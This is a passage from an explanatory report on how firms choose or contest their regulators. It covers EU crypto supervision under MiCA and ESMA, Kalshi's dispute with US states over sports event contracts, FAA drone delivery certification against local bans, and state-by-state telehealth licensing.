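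Blocking another country's licence would hurt France too, because French firms depend on other countries accepting theirs. PYMNTS reports that Barbat-Layani repeated the warning in 2026, but also said that blocking a licence would be a "serious collective failure". The threat seems to have been most useful as an argument for changing the law.

### The proposal to move supervision to ESMA

The Commission went further than the three regulators had asked. On 4 December 2025 it published a package that would amend 19 EU laws, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union*. ESMA would replace national regulators as the supervisor of every crypto-asset service provider with a MiCA authorisation, regardless of size. Banks and other firms that offer crypto services without such an authorisation would stay with their national regulator unless crypto became their main activity (Regulation Tomorrow's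 *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025)). The EU had already centralised supervision of general-purpose AI models under the Commission.

The package would also give ESMA more power over national regulators where they keep their role. ESMA could require a national regulator to seek its opinion, order corrections after serious supervisory failures, and suspend a firm's right to operate across borders if the firm had seriously broken EU law (Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*). That last power would be easier to use than France's "atomic weapon", because the EU's own regulator would make the decision, rather than a country with its own firms to protect.

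ESMA, which would gain powers under the proposal, welcomed it and said it was ready for the work. Malta had already opposed the idea when the three regulators raised it, arguing that centralisation would add a layer of bureaucracy. Luxembourg and Ireland, which also host many financial firms that serve the rest of the EU, preferred closer cooperation between national regulators. Their objection was partly about jobs and influence, but it also has a practical basis, because ESMA has supervised few firms directly and would need to build the expertise that its own reviewers had praised in Malta.

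Some of the hardest bargaining was over other parts of the package. Germany wanted its own regulator to keep supervising the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse. Belgium was the only country to abstain on the compromise, because it wanted to keep control of Euroclear, the securities depository that holds frozen Russian assets (Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*).

The finance ministers agreed their position on 9 October 2026. Only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Mulder puts the number at ten to fifteen. Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, accepted the compromise, according to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026). Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, praised it as a step towards deeper integration.

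On 7 December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a similar approach to crypto, under which ESMA would supervise only significant providers (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes*, 2026). The Parliament and the ministers must still negotiate a final text, so Malta still supervises the exchanges that chose it. The Commission has also been consulting since September on whether MiCA as a whole is still suitable, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU launches consultation on future of crypto regulation* (2026).

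The ministers' version is close to what France, Austria and Italy requested in 2025. Because trading is so concentrated, moving ten to fifteen firms to ESMA could cover most EU customers while leaving the national regulators with most of the licensees. One weakness is that the national regulators, including the one that licensed the firm, would sit on a board that could pause most of ESMA's decisions, a mechanism Mulder calls a "handbrake". Another is that a new exchange could still choose its first regulator, gain customers across the EU on that approval, and come under ESMA only once it was large.

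## Kalshi's federal exchange licence and state gambling law

The exchanges that chose Malta rely on a passport set out in EU law. Kalshi, a New York company that runs an online prediction market, claims a similar right under its federal licence. It argues that the licence lets it offer sports contracts in all fifty states, regardless of their gambling laws. No statute expressly grants that right, and Kalshi has been fighting state officials over it in courts across the country since 2025.

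### What Kalshi sells and what its licence covers

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Las Vegas Raiders win a game by more than 7.5 points, and its price is 40 cents. One customer buys 100 contracts for $40, and another pays $60 for the other side. Whoever is right collects $100, less any fees. At that price, traders seem to put the chance of such a win at about 40 per cent. If the price rises to 55 cents during the game, the first customer can sell for $55 and make $15 before fees, without waiting for the result.

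A $40 bet with a bookmaker at odds of 3 to 2 would also return $100. But a bookmaker sets the odds and makes money when customers lose, while an exchange matches customers with one another and charges fees.

Kalshi's licence makes it a designated contract market, an exchange on which the CFTC lets the public trade futures and related contracts. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC authority over swaps, a broad class of contracts whose payments depend on a price, a rate or an event. The act also made designated markets the only place where ordinary people may trade swaps. The CFTC reviewed Kalshi for nine months before designating it in 2020, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (Porter, 2026). Kalshi offered no contracts on elections or sport at the time.

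A licensed exchange can add products by self-certification, which means filing a written statement that the new contract complies with the law and the CFTC's rules. It can open trading the next business day. This makes sense for routine products, since an exchange that already trades wheat futures shouldn't have to wait months to list a slightly different version. But self-certification also lets a company use its licence for a business the regulator never considered when granting it.

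Congress included a "special rule" in Dodd-Frank that lets the CFTC ban event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, illegal activity or something similar if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC went further in 2011 with Rule 40.11, which prohibited exchanges from listing any contracts involving those activities.

### Kalshi's suit against its own regulator

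In June 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC refused to allow them, on the grounds that they involved gaming and activity that is illegal in some states. It had been strict before. In 2012 it refused contracts from the exchange Nadex, and in 2021 ErisX withdrew contracts of its own (CFTC, 2026). A reputation for leniency on event contracts is therefore very unlikely to have drawn Kalshi to the CFTC.

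Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the election contracts involved neither gaming nor illegal activity. An appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, so Kalshi could sell the contracts before the presidential election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

Kalshi had won partly by distinguishing elections from games. It told the appeals court that a contract on the Super Bowl would involve gaming, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". In January 2025, a month after a competitor had done the same, Kalshi certified contracts on sport. The CFTC opened no review, so Kalshi could tell the states that its sports contracts were legal under federal law, although no federal official had formally approved them.

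### Kalshi's argument and the states' replies

By then nearly 40 states had legalised some form of sports betting, and most of the rest banned it. In March 2025 Nevada and New Jersey sent Kalshi cease-and-desist letters. Nevada's gaming board called Kalshi an unlicensed sports pool. New Jersey's constitution restricts betting on college sport, and state law allows fines of up to $100,000. The Tennessee Attorney General (2026) complained that FanDuel, DraftKings and BetMGM sell the same products as Kalshi in Tennessee but need a state licence, follow consumer-protection rules and pay taxes.

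Kalshi sued to block enforcement, relying on the Commodity Exchange Act, which gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a designated market. Swaps include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Sports results matter financially to sponsors, broadcasters and host cities, so Kalshi argues that a contract on a football game is a swap and that state gambling law does not apply to it.

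The states reply that the outcome of a game is not an "event" in the ordinary sense, and that almost anything has some financial consequence if one traces its effects far enough. They also point out that if a bet on the Raiders is a swap, as Kalshi's definition implies, then ordinary people may place it only on a designated market, and every sportsbook in Las Vegas is breaking federal law.

### The appeals courts divide

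Federal trial judges split before the appeals courts ruled. Judges in New Jersey, Tennessee and Arizona sided with Kalshi, while those in Maryland, Ohio and New York did not. A judge in Nevada first granted an injunction and later dissolved it.

| Date | Court | Who opposed Kalshi | Result for Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2026 | Third Circuit | New Jersey | Won, 2–1 |
| 28 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Nevada | Lost on sport, 3–0; election contracts sent back to the trial judge |
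| September 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Two Native American tribes | Lost |
| September 2026 | Sixth Circuit | Ohio and Tennessee | Lost |
| 18 November 2026 | Fourth Circuit | Maryland | Lost, divided panel |

All of these rulings concern temporary orders, so no appeals court has finally decided what federal law displaces. Courts apply different tests for such orders. The Third Circuit required only a "reasonable" chance of success, which it said can be below 50%, while the Ninth asked whether Kalshi was likely to win. A company could in theory pass one test and fail the other even if both courts read the law the same way. But the two courts also interpreted the word "swap" differently.

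The Ninth and Third Circuits agreed that federal law displaces state regulation of swaps on a designated market, but disagreed about whether sports contracts are swaps. The Ninth Circuit's Nevada ruling, *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson, 2026), based this displacement on the words "exclusive jurisdiction". Kalshi lost there because the judges thought sports contracts were sports bets and therefore not swaps. In the Third Circuit, Judge Porter thought the definition of a swap plainly covered them, and that letting each state ban them would recreate the patchwork of state rules that Congress had replaced in 1974.

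The literal text seems to favour Kalshi. Judge Roth, who dissented in the Third Circuit, conceded that the contracts "fit comfortably within the statutory definition", and Nelson accepted that the broadest reading might cover them. The states have the better argument about what Congress meant. Kalshi's reading implies that Congress handed sports betting to a derivatives regulator, without mentioning it, in a law about Wall Street written after the 2008 crisis, and nobody suggested this until more than a decade later.

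Nelson also objected to the weight Kalshi placed on self-certification. If an exchange certified a contract that paid out on someone's death and the CFTC did nothing, nobody would conclude that states had lost the power to regulate life insurance. This is probably the most important point for early licensing in general, because it distinguishes what a regulator has examined and allowed from what a licensee has merely filed.

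The disputes have spread beyond these cases. New York sued a Coinbase subsidiary over prediction markets, and small banks cited that suit when they opposed Coinbase's trust charter. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in October 2026, a day after the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

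New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case (Allyn, September 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Ohio led 38 other states in support (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). By early November the court had three petitions before it. Kalshi now accepts that the appeals courts disagree, but has asked the justices to wait for a new CFTC rule (ReadWrite, 8 December 2026, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*).

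### How the CFTC changed sides

Kalshi wants the justices to wait for the CFTC, which has changed a great deal since Kalshi sued it in 2023. As late as September 2025, CFTC staff were warning exchanges to prepare for state lawsuits over sports contracts and to plan how they would close out customers' positions. In February 2026 the CFTC (2026) withdrew that warning, together with a 2024 proposal on event contracts. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, dismissed the proposal as the previous administration's "frolic into merit regulation".

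The same month the CFTC told the Ninth Circuit that state gambling regulators were trying to "invade" its jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way*. It has since sued several states itself. Its rule changes have also followed the weak points in Kalshi's case closely:

- **Sportsbooks.** In October 2026 it excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into it, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*. Las Vegas bookmakers would then be safe even if Kalshi's reading is right.
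- **Blocking customers by state.** The Ninth Circuit had said that Kalshi could obey both federal and state law by shutting out customers in Nevada. The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) reported in November that the CFTC was pressing exchanges to ease such geographic limits.
- **The ban on gaming contracts.** On 4 December it approved a replacement for Rule 40.11 that allows most sports contracts. It still bars those on injuries, referees' decisions, fights and school sport.

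The exclusion for sportsbooks solves one problem, but if the same bet on the Raiders is a swap on Kalshi and a wager at Caesars, the difference lies in who sells it. That is close to what the states have been arguing.

Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, wrote to the Ninth Circuit that the new Rule 40.11, which takes effect 60 days after official publication, makes the court's reading of the old rule moot (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*). Havemann is right on that point, since the judges wrote that the old ban would control only until the CFTC amended it. But they also held that sports contracts are probably not swaps at all, and a new list of permitted contracts does not resolve that issue.

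The October proposal to redefine swaps could matter more. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but Congress expressly authorised the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" this term, and judges still give weight to such delegations. The agencies can't, however, define the term more broadly than the statute allows.

Congress could settle the matter with a short amendment. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop CFTC-registered exchanges from offering sports and casino-style contracts, but it has not become law.

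### Growth while the question was open

Sports contracts almost immediately became most of Kalshi's business, accounting for more than 90 per cent of its trades in 2025 and 95 per cent of its revenue. Kalshi advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 ...". Total trading on designated markets passed $25 billion that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*.

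An analyst at the bank Macquarie, whom Sieroty quotes, put customers' trading at $30.8 billion in November 2026, almost six times the figure a year earlier. The annual and monthly totals may not count trades in the same way, but the growth is very large on any measure. Kalshi handled $20.1 billion of the November total. Sports contracts across the industry came to $18.8 billion, slightly more than Americans staked with online sportsbooks. That comparison overstates the exchanges' relative size, because a customer who buys a contract and sells it an hour later adds to the volume twice.

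This growth has not persuaded judges to leave Kalshi alone. The Ninth Circuit called its potential losses largely self-inflicted, because it had expanded knowing that state law was in dispute, and thought a company of its size could afford to block customers in Nevada. The court also reasoned that Congress would have spoken clearly before moving sports betting, an industry worth billions of dollars, from the states to a federal agency.

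Outside the courts, the growth of prediction markets has probably made reversal harder. DraftKings, a sportsbook company with state licences to protect, now runs its own prediction business, which traded $872 million in November, and FanDuel and bet365 are competing for the same customers. Companies that might have lobbied for the states' position now have a financial interest in both sides. The CFTC has also staked its authority on the outcome, and a later chairman who disagreed would have to write new rules and close markets that millions of people may be using by then. But that growth also helped unite 39 states, a Native American tribe and the NFL in support of a request for the Supreme Court to step in.

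The effect on customers is harder to judge. Defenders of the licence can point out that Kalshi has a federal supervisor, and that LedgerX's customers kept their money under the same supervisor when FTX collapsed. But state gambling law tries to limit addiction, and in many states it taxes betting to pay for public programmes. A licence written for derivatives exchanges was not designed to do either. Kalshi says it has no reason to want its customers to lose, because it is not the bookmaker. But an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, also trades on the exchange, and according to Nelson's opinion, Kalshi removed all mention of the affiliate from a help page shortly after Nevada raised the point in court.

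Sport fell from 91 per cent of Kalshi's volume at the start of 2026 to 58 per cent in November, so a Supreme Court ruling for the states would now threaten a smaller share of its business. The non-sport volume, $8.4 billion a month, would still be at some risk, because Nevada also considers Kalshi's election contracts illegal, and the Ninth Circuit left that question for the trial judge.

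## Drone companies, the federal aviation regulator and local bans

Federal law clearly covers drones, while Kalshi and the states disagree about whether it covers bets on football games. A drone is legally an aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is in charge of US flight safety. But delivery drones fly low over gardens, schools and parks, where cities are used to making the rules, and many cities have restricted or banned drones.

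### Who controls low-altitude flight

The FAA has sole authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace. States and cities can regulate matters such as zoning, privacy and trespass, even if their laws affect drones. In *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), a fact sheet for state and local officials, the FAA says its authority over safety and efficiency applies at every height. On this view, a city can't write safety rules for a drone ten feet off the ground, but it can punish someone who uses that drone to look through a bedroom window.

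| Local law | Would federal law displace it, on the FAA's view? |
|---|---|
| Ban on drones over the whole city, even to protect privacy | Very likely |
| Licences or safety courses for drone pilots | Yes |
| Privacy limits on low flights over schools or parks | Probably not |
| Rules on where drones take off and land | Probably not |

The last row matters a great deal to a delivery company because it needs depots. A city that can't stop drones from flying over it may still be able to block the depot.

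Commercial carriers have some extra protection from local rules. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrides state and local laws that significantly affect the prices, routes or services of an air carrier with federal permission to operate between states. The Department of Transportation grants that permission separately from the FAA's safety certificate. A local rule that is valid against a hobbyist may therefore be invalid against a delivery company. A company might even argue that a city interferes with its services by refusing every depot site.

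The fact sheet is only the agency's reading of the law, and Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, disagrees with much of it. In *A Tale of Two Sovereigns* (2018), she argues that states have the stronger claim to the air up to 500 feet because they have always governed the people and land within their borders, while the federal government can act there mainly through its power over interstate commerce. Her argument is strongest when applied to a farmer who flies a drone over the farmer's own field, and weaker when applied to a national company that carries parcels for money.

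### Singer v. City of Newton

Newton, a city near Boston, passed a drone ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Offenders got one warning and then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a Newton resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four of its provisions. Judge William Young struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts:

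- **Registration.** Owners had to register their drones with the city clerk. The FAA had already said that no state or city could add its own registration requirement without FAA approval.
- **Flights over private land.** Pilots needed the owner's permission to fly below 400 feet.
- **Flights over city land.** Pilots needed the city's permission at any height. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so the two permission rules together left nowhere in Newton to fly without the consent of whoever owned the land below.
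- **Line of sight.** Operators had to keep their drones in view. The FAA has its own rule on this and can waive it, and Young held that a city can't interfere with federal safety rules.

According to *Local Drone Law Preempted in first of its kind ruling* (Greenberg and Long, 2017), the Newton decision was the first in which a federal court struck down a local drone ordinance. But Judge Young rejected Singer's broader argument that federal law left cities no role. Newton's ban on using drones for surveillance survived because Singer had not challenged it, and Young said the city was free to redraft the rest. A narrower ordinance, perhaps one limited to low flights over schools, would have had a better chance of being upheld.

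The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Young also deferred to the FAA's 2015 fact sheet as the agency's interpretation of its own rules, a form of deference the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019. He thought that Congress and the FAA might have accepted some "co-regulation" of drones, but the FAA has since taken a stricter position, and in its 2023 fact sheet it denies that co-regulation extends to safety or airspace.

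Singer held no air-carrier licence, so the ruling against the ordinance relied on federal rules that apply to everyone. A drone company benefits from the ruling whether or not it was first to get a certificate. Kalshi, in contrast, bases its whole argument on its own licence.

### A licence written for aeroplanes

The FAA's rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, so they don't suit most deliveries. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains that a small drone can carry other people's goods for pay out of sight only if its operator has an air-carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter planes and small commuter airlines. Delivery companies therefore couldn't choose their regulator, only whether to apply early under rules that fitted them badly or wait for rules written for drones.

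Certification has five phases, which for a drone company involve these main steps:

1. The company describes the planned operation, including its purpose, its area and the type of drone.
2. It shows that the drone has an airworthiness certificate, or asks for an exemption from that requirement.
3. It goes through the aviation rules and shows that it complies with them, or asks for exemptions from those it can't meet.
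4. The FAA assesses the environmental effects, including noise.
5. FAA staff inspect the company's facilities, watch test flights and examine its pilots. If they are satisfied, the FAA issues the certificate.

Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, received the first certificate in April 2019 and delivered food and medicines to homes in Virginia. The certificate allowed only one named pilot and one flight at a time, according to Wiley Connect's *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. UPS Flight Forward, a subsidiary of the parcel company, received the first standard certificate that autumn and carried medical supplies around a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina. A standard certificate does not limit the size of the operation, although the FAA must authorise each type of operation. The FAA upgraded Wing's certificate to a standard one in October.

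Both companies were in a federal pilot programme for testing drones, but they still had to go through the ordinary certification process. By April 2025 the FAA had certified only seven drone carriers.

Many of the exemptions removed requirements that make no sense without a pilot on board, such as carrying a flight manual. Before its 2023 amendment, UPS's exemption covered all or part of 26 sections of the aviation rules, including those on minimum heights, fuel reserves and altimeters. Other exemptions were more substantial. AIN (2021) reported that the FAA had allowed UPS to use remote pilots without commercial pilot certificates, which could help the whole industry to recruit.

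The FAA attached dozens of conditions in return. One required UPS to post enough observers to watch the sky for at least two miles around each drone. In March 2023 UPS, which had completed more than 10,000 flights by then, asked to replace the observers on some routes with ground radar and to let pilots in Kentucky control flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. The FAA asked for a risk assessment and test results in June, received them in July and approved the change in September, as the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) records. Under the new system, software warns the pilot when another aircraft is likely to come too close, and the pilot must move the drone away.

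UPS's drone program is one of the better examples for defenders of early licensing. UPS started small, the FAA collected evidence from its flights, and the company could expand only after the agency had examined the next step. Kalshi, by contrast, could self-certify its sports contracts.

The terms granted to UPS, the first licensee, soon became a model that its rivals could also use. When Wing asked for a similar exemption, the FAA said that its reasons for granting UPS's also applied to Wing, according to Revolution.aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*. Six of the ten public comments supported Wing, including one from UPS, its competitor.

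The requests have also moved beyond rules that obviously don't fit drones. In December 2025 the FAA published a request from Zipline, another delivery company, to be excused from randomly testing its staff for drugs and alcohol and from reporting some mechanical problems (the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2025)). Zipline may have good reasons, but these rules are not obviously pointless for a company that flies drones over houses.

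The exemptions displaced the FAA's own rules but not local law. One of Wing's FAA waivers includes a disclaimer that it does not waive "any State law or local ordinance", and the FAA expects companies to follow local zoning rules when they choose depot sites. A company therefore can't treat the waiver itself as permission to ignore a city's ordinances, though the disclaimer doesn't make an otherwise invalid ordinance valid.

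Drone deliveries can disturb residents under a flight path even if they never order anything. The FAA has completed more than 20 environmental assessments of individual delivery proposals, and every one found no significant impact. The agency accepts that noise below its threshold for significance can still bother people, and it tells companies to respond to residents' concerns. Residents can comment on an assessment, but they have much more influence over where the depot goes.

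### Part 108, the general rule

Granting exemptions one company at a time is slow. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, and the agency published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load and flying up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Supply Chain Dive reports that a company with no more than 100 drones, each weighing 55 pounds or less, could deliver to suburbs under a permit. Larger operations would need a certificate.

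The early exemptions probably influenced the proposal, though how much is hard to say. The FAA had six years of experience with licensed carriers and had run its pilot programmes partly to prepare for later rules. The proposal also relies on electronic detection and traffic-management services, as UPS's exemption had begun to do when radar replaced the company's observers.

However, the proposal goes much further on right of way than UPS's exemption, which requires the drone's pilot to keep clear of other aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to the drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports, flying in busy controlled airspace or flying over the most densely populated areas. Private pilots, who had no part in any company's exemption, would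 therefore share responsibility for avoiding collisions.

The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other. The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, as Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

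More than seven years after Wing's first certificate, American drone delivery still runs on exemptions from aeroplane rules. Companies protecting a head start don't seem to have caused the delay. Zipline's aviation counsel welcomed the proposal, even though it would make entry easier for competitors. But Zipline would also gain from simpler rules, unlike RCA, which had little to gain from FM radio.

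### Going abroad first

Several companies started flying abroad while American rules were still unsuitable. Zipline began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, under an agreement with the government. Wing tested deliveries in Australia and won approval for a regular service in Canberra in April 2019, two weeks before it received its American certificate. Amazon agreed with the British authorities in 2016 to test flights beyond the operator's sight, and made its first customer delivery near Cambridge that December.

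| Company | Early flights abroad | US air-carrier certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Australia, from 2014 | April 2019 |
| Amazon | Britain, from 2016 | August 2020 |
| Zipline | Rwanda, from 2016 | June 2022 |

Wing's foreign experience helped it. The FAA said that Wing had met its "rigorous safety requirements" and cited thousands of safe flights in Australia as part of the evidence, according to AASHTO Journal's *FAA Certifies First Drone Delivery Company for Commercial Operation*. But the FAA treated those flights as safety data and did not accept the Australian approval in place of its own. American aviation law does not let drone carriers operate on a foreign approval, so each company went through the same five phases and asked for its own exemptions.

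Going abroad did not guarantee a quick decision at home either. Zipline had been flying in Rwanda for almost six years before it became the fourth certified drone carrier. UPS got its certificate much sooner without running a drone service abroad, although Matternet, which made its drones, had already carried hospital samples in Switzerland. Zipline may have applied later, so the gap doesn't show that the FAA ignored its record. By April 2024 Zipline had made a million deliveries on four continents, including some under FAA waivers, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*.

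Amazon used its foreign tests to put political pressure on the FAA. In March 2015 one of its executives told a Senate committee that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the model was already obsolete, and that other countries had let the company start testing within a month or two. In April the FAA cleared Amazon to test a newer drone. The timing suggests that the complaint may have helped, but the application was already under way.

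The foreign regulators also had different reasons to approve drone deliveries. Rwanda wanted blood to reach hospitals that were hours away by road, so it could reasonably accept more risk than the FAA would for delivering takeaway meals in a Virginia suburb. A flight record from rural Rwanda is good evidence that a drone is reliable, but weaker evidence about flights in crowded airspace.

### Lobbying states to overrule cities

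States and cities control zoning and privacy even when a drone company has a federal certificate. To deal with local bans, the industry therefore turned to state governments, which give cities their powers and can take them away. This is an example of venue shifting. Lori Yue, a professor at Columbia Business School, told the school that where authorities overlap, new industries can "choose a regulator that they deem would be more favorable".

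Yue and Wang (2023), in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting*, tested whether drone companies did this. They followed four drone trade associations in all 50 states from 2013 to 2019, for a total of 350 observations, one per state per year. They counted 797 local bans in 27 states. That total includes partial bans, such as those covering only parks or public events, and counts a county's ban once for every town in the county, so there were fewer than 797 separate decisions.

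By 2019, 16 states had passed laws overruling local drone rules. Yue and Wang scored each state 0 for not overruling local rules, 1 for partly overruling them and 2 for fully overruling them. Florida scored 1 because its 2017 law stopped cities from regulating drone flights but let them keep rules on nuisance and voyeurism. Utah scored 2 because its law of the same year barred any local rule on private drone use.

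In the first of the study's two steps, Yue and Wang found that the associations hired more lobbyists in states with more local bans. The link was stronger in states that voted more Republican overall than the places with bans, and in states that had already overruled local rules on e-cigarettes or services like ride-hailing. The associations also seemed to learn from successes in other states, but that effect disappeared when Yue and Wang tested all three influences together.

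The second step linked lobbying to law. One more lobbyist was associated with a rise of 0.04 in the state's score the following year. That is large relative to the average of 0.09, but tiny on a scale that runs to 2. The size is less certain than the direction, because the lobbyist figures seem to be on a logarithmic scale, as in the first step.

States with many bans differ from other states in ways that might also attract lobbyists. To account for this, Yue and Wang used the share of days with winds above 35 miles an hour to predict bans. Drones crash more often in high winds, and crashes lead to bans. West Hollywood, for example, banned drones in 2016 after one hit power lines on a windy day and cut off electricity to hundreds of homes. Wind should have no direct effect on how many lobbyists a trade association hires.

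The study then weighted the observations so that windy states no longer had more bans than calm ones in the weighted data. This makes the comparison fairer only if wind affects lobbying in some way other than through bans, and the study used wind because it shouldn't. The weighting therefore does little about factors that could drive both bans and lobbying, such as sudden growth in local drone businesses. For those, the study relies on its control variables and on comparing each state with itself over time.

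Yue and Wang used the windy-day weights only for the first step. For the 0.04 result, they weighted by the number of model-aircraft events in each state, on the theory that hobbyists' networks help the industry to organise, and the same objection applies. They calculate that bias would have to account for about 80 per cent of that estimate to overturn it, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule out a large bias.

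The study measures lobbying and did not record which companies held FAA certificates, so it can't show whether licensed carriers had more success against local bans than other drone companies. Most of the period it covers came before the FAA issued the first certificates. The industry had started asking states to overrule cities years before Wing or UPS had a licence. Yue and Wang warn that persuading states to do this can permanently change who has authority over a new industry.

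## Telehealth companies and the rule that the patient's state decides

States have much more power over medicine than over drones. Each state licenses doctors through a medical board, and a doctor who treats someone by phone or video, known as telehealth, generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is at the time. A doctor in Dallas who advises a patient in Tulsa needs an Oklahoma licence, which Oklahoma's board can take away. A telehealth company therefore can't open a whole market with one approval, as crypto exchanges did in Malta.

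### The patient-location rule and its exceptions

A telehealth company usually has no medical licence. Many states don't let ordinary corporations practise medicine, so the company typically contracts with medical practices whose doctors are licensed in each state it serves. It can choose which states to enter first and which to avoid, but it can't choose a lenient board to oversee care in a strict state. A lenient board also has less to gain than State C had in the invented example, because the patients it fails to protect are its own residents.

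Most states let an out-of-state specialist advise a local doctor who stays in charge of the patient, and some let doctors follow up with existing patients who are travelling. Since 2019, Florida has let out-of-state clinicians treat Floridians if they register instead of getting a full licence, though it can still discipline them. The broadest exception is a 2018 federal rule that lets Department of Veterans Affairs clinicians licensed in one state treat veterans by video in any other, whatever state law requires. This makes their licence a passport, but the rule covers only federal employees. Nearly every state relaxed its licensing rules early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and most later restored them.

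American doctors take national exams, so a second state's licence adds little evidence of competence. The rule has also led some patients to drive across a state line to take a video call from a parked car. Its defenders answer that states differ on what doctors may prescribe, and that a patient who is harmed needs a local board with power over the doctor.

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement that more than 40 states have joined, reduces the paperwork without changing the rule. It has issued licences since 2017, in three steps:

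1. The doctor applies through a home state, which must be where the doctor lives, does at least a quarter of their work or has an employer.
2. The home state checks exams, specialist certification, and any disciplinary or criminal record.
3. The doctor picks other member states and pays each one's fee. Each board then issues its own full licence without repeating the checks.

Under a passport, the third step would be unnecessary. Under the compact, medicine takes place where the patient is, and every board that issues a licence can discipline the doctor. If the home state revokes its licence, the doctor loses the others too. A separate compact gives nurses something closer to a passport, letting them work in all its member states on one licence. But that licence has to come from the state where the nurse lives, and it doesn't cover the extra authority nurse practitioners need to prescribe.

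### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

Teladoc, a company founded in Dallas, sold phone consultations with doctors who held Texas licences, so the patient-location rule was no obstacle in its home state. But the Texas Medical Board objected to how those doctors practised, and in April 2015 it adopted a rule that a doctor had to see a patient face to face before prescribing any medicine. A first visit by video counted only if the patient was at a clinic or similar site with a health worker present.

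Teladoc sued the Texas board in federal court under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. State bodies are normally immune from such suits. But in February 2015 the Supreme Court had ruled against a North Carolina dental board that tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. It held that a board controlled by members of the trade it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Twelve of the Texas board's nineteen members were doctors, so Teladoc could argue that a group of doctors had agreed to ban a cheaper rival.

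Judge Robert Pitman suspended the rule in May 2015, a few days before it was due to take effect, citing evidence that a Teladoc consultation cost about $40 and an office visit about $145. In December he rejected the board's immunity argument and let the case continue. The board appealed, then withdrew its appeal in October 2016, after the federal antitrust agencies had backed Teladoc.

No court decided whether the Texas medical board's rule was illegal. In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that let doctors take on new patients by video, or by phone if they also had relevant records or images, and Teladoc dropped its suit later that year. The company had gone to federal court and then to the legislature because it could not choose another medical board for Texans, and the same board continued to license and discipline its doctors after the law passed.

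Few companies outside the professions could use the same antitrust argument, because it depends on a regulator whose members compete with the firms they regulate. An agency staffed by civil servants would keep its antitrust immunity.

### Prescribing controlled drugs remotely

For controlled drugs, such as opioids and the stimulants that treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), federal law adds a requirement that no state can waive. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. It is named after a Californian teenager who died after taking painkillers he bought online, prescribed by a doctor he had never met. The exceptions include public health emergencies and a special registration that Congress told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to create. In 2018 Congress gave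 the DEA a year to create it, but the agency did not publish a detailed proposal until January 2025. Under that proposal, clinicians would also have to register for each state where they have patients.

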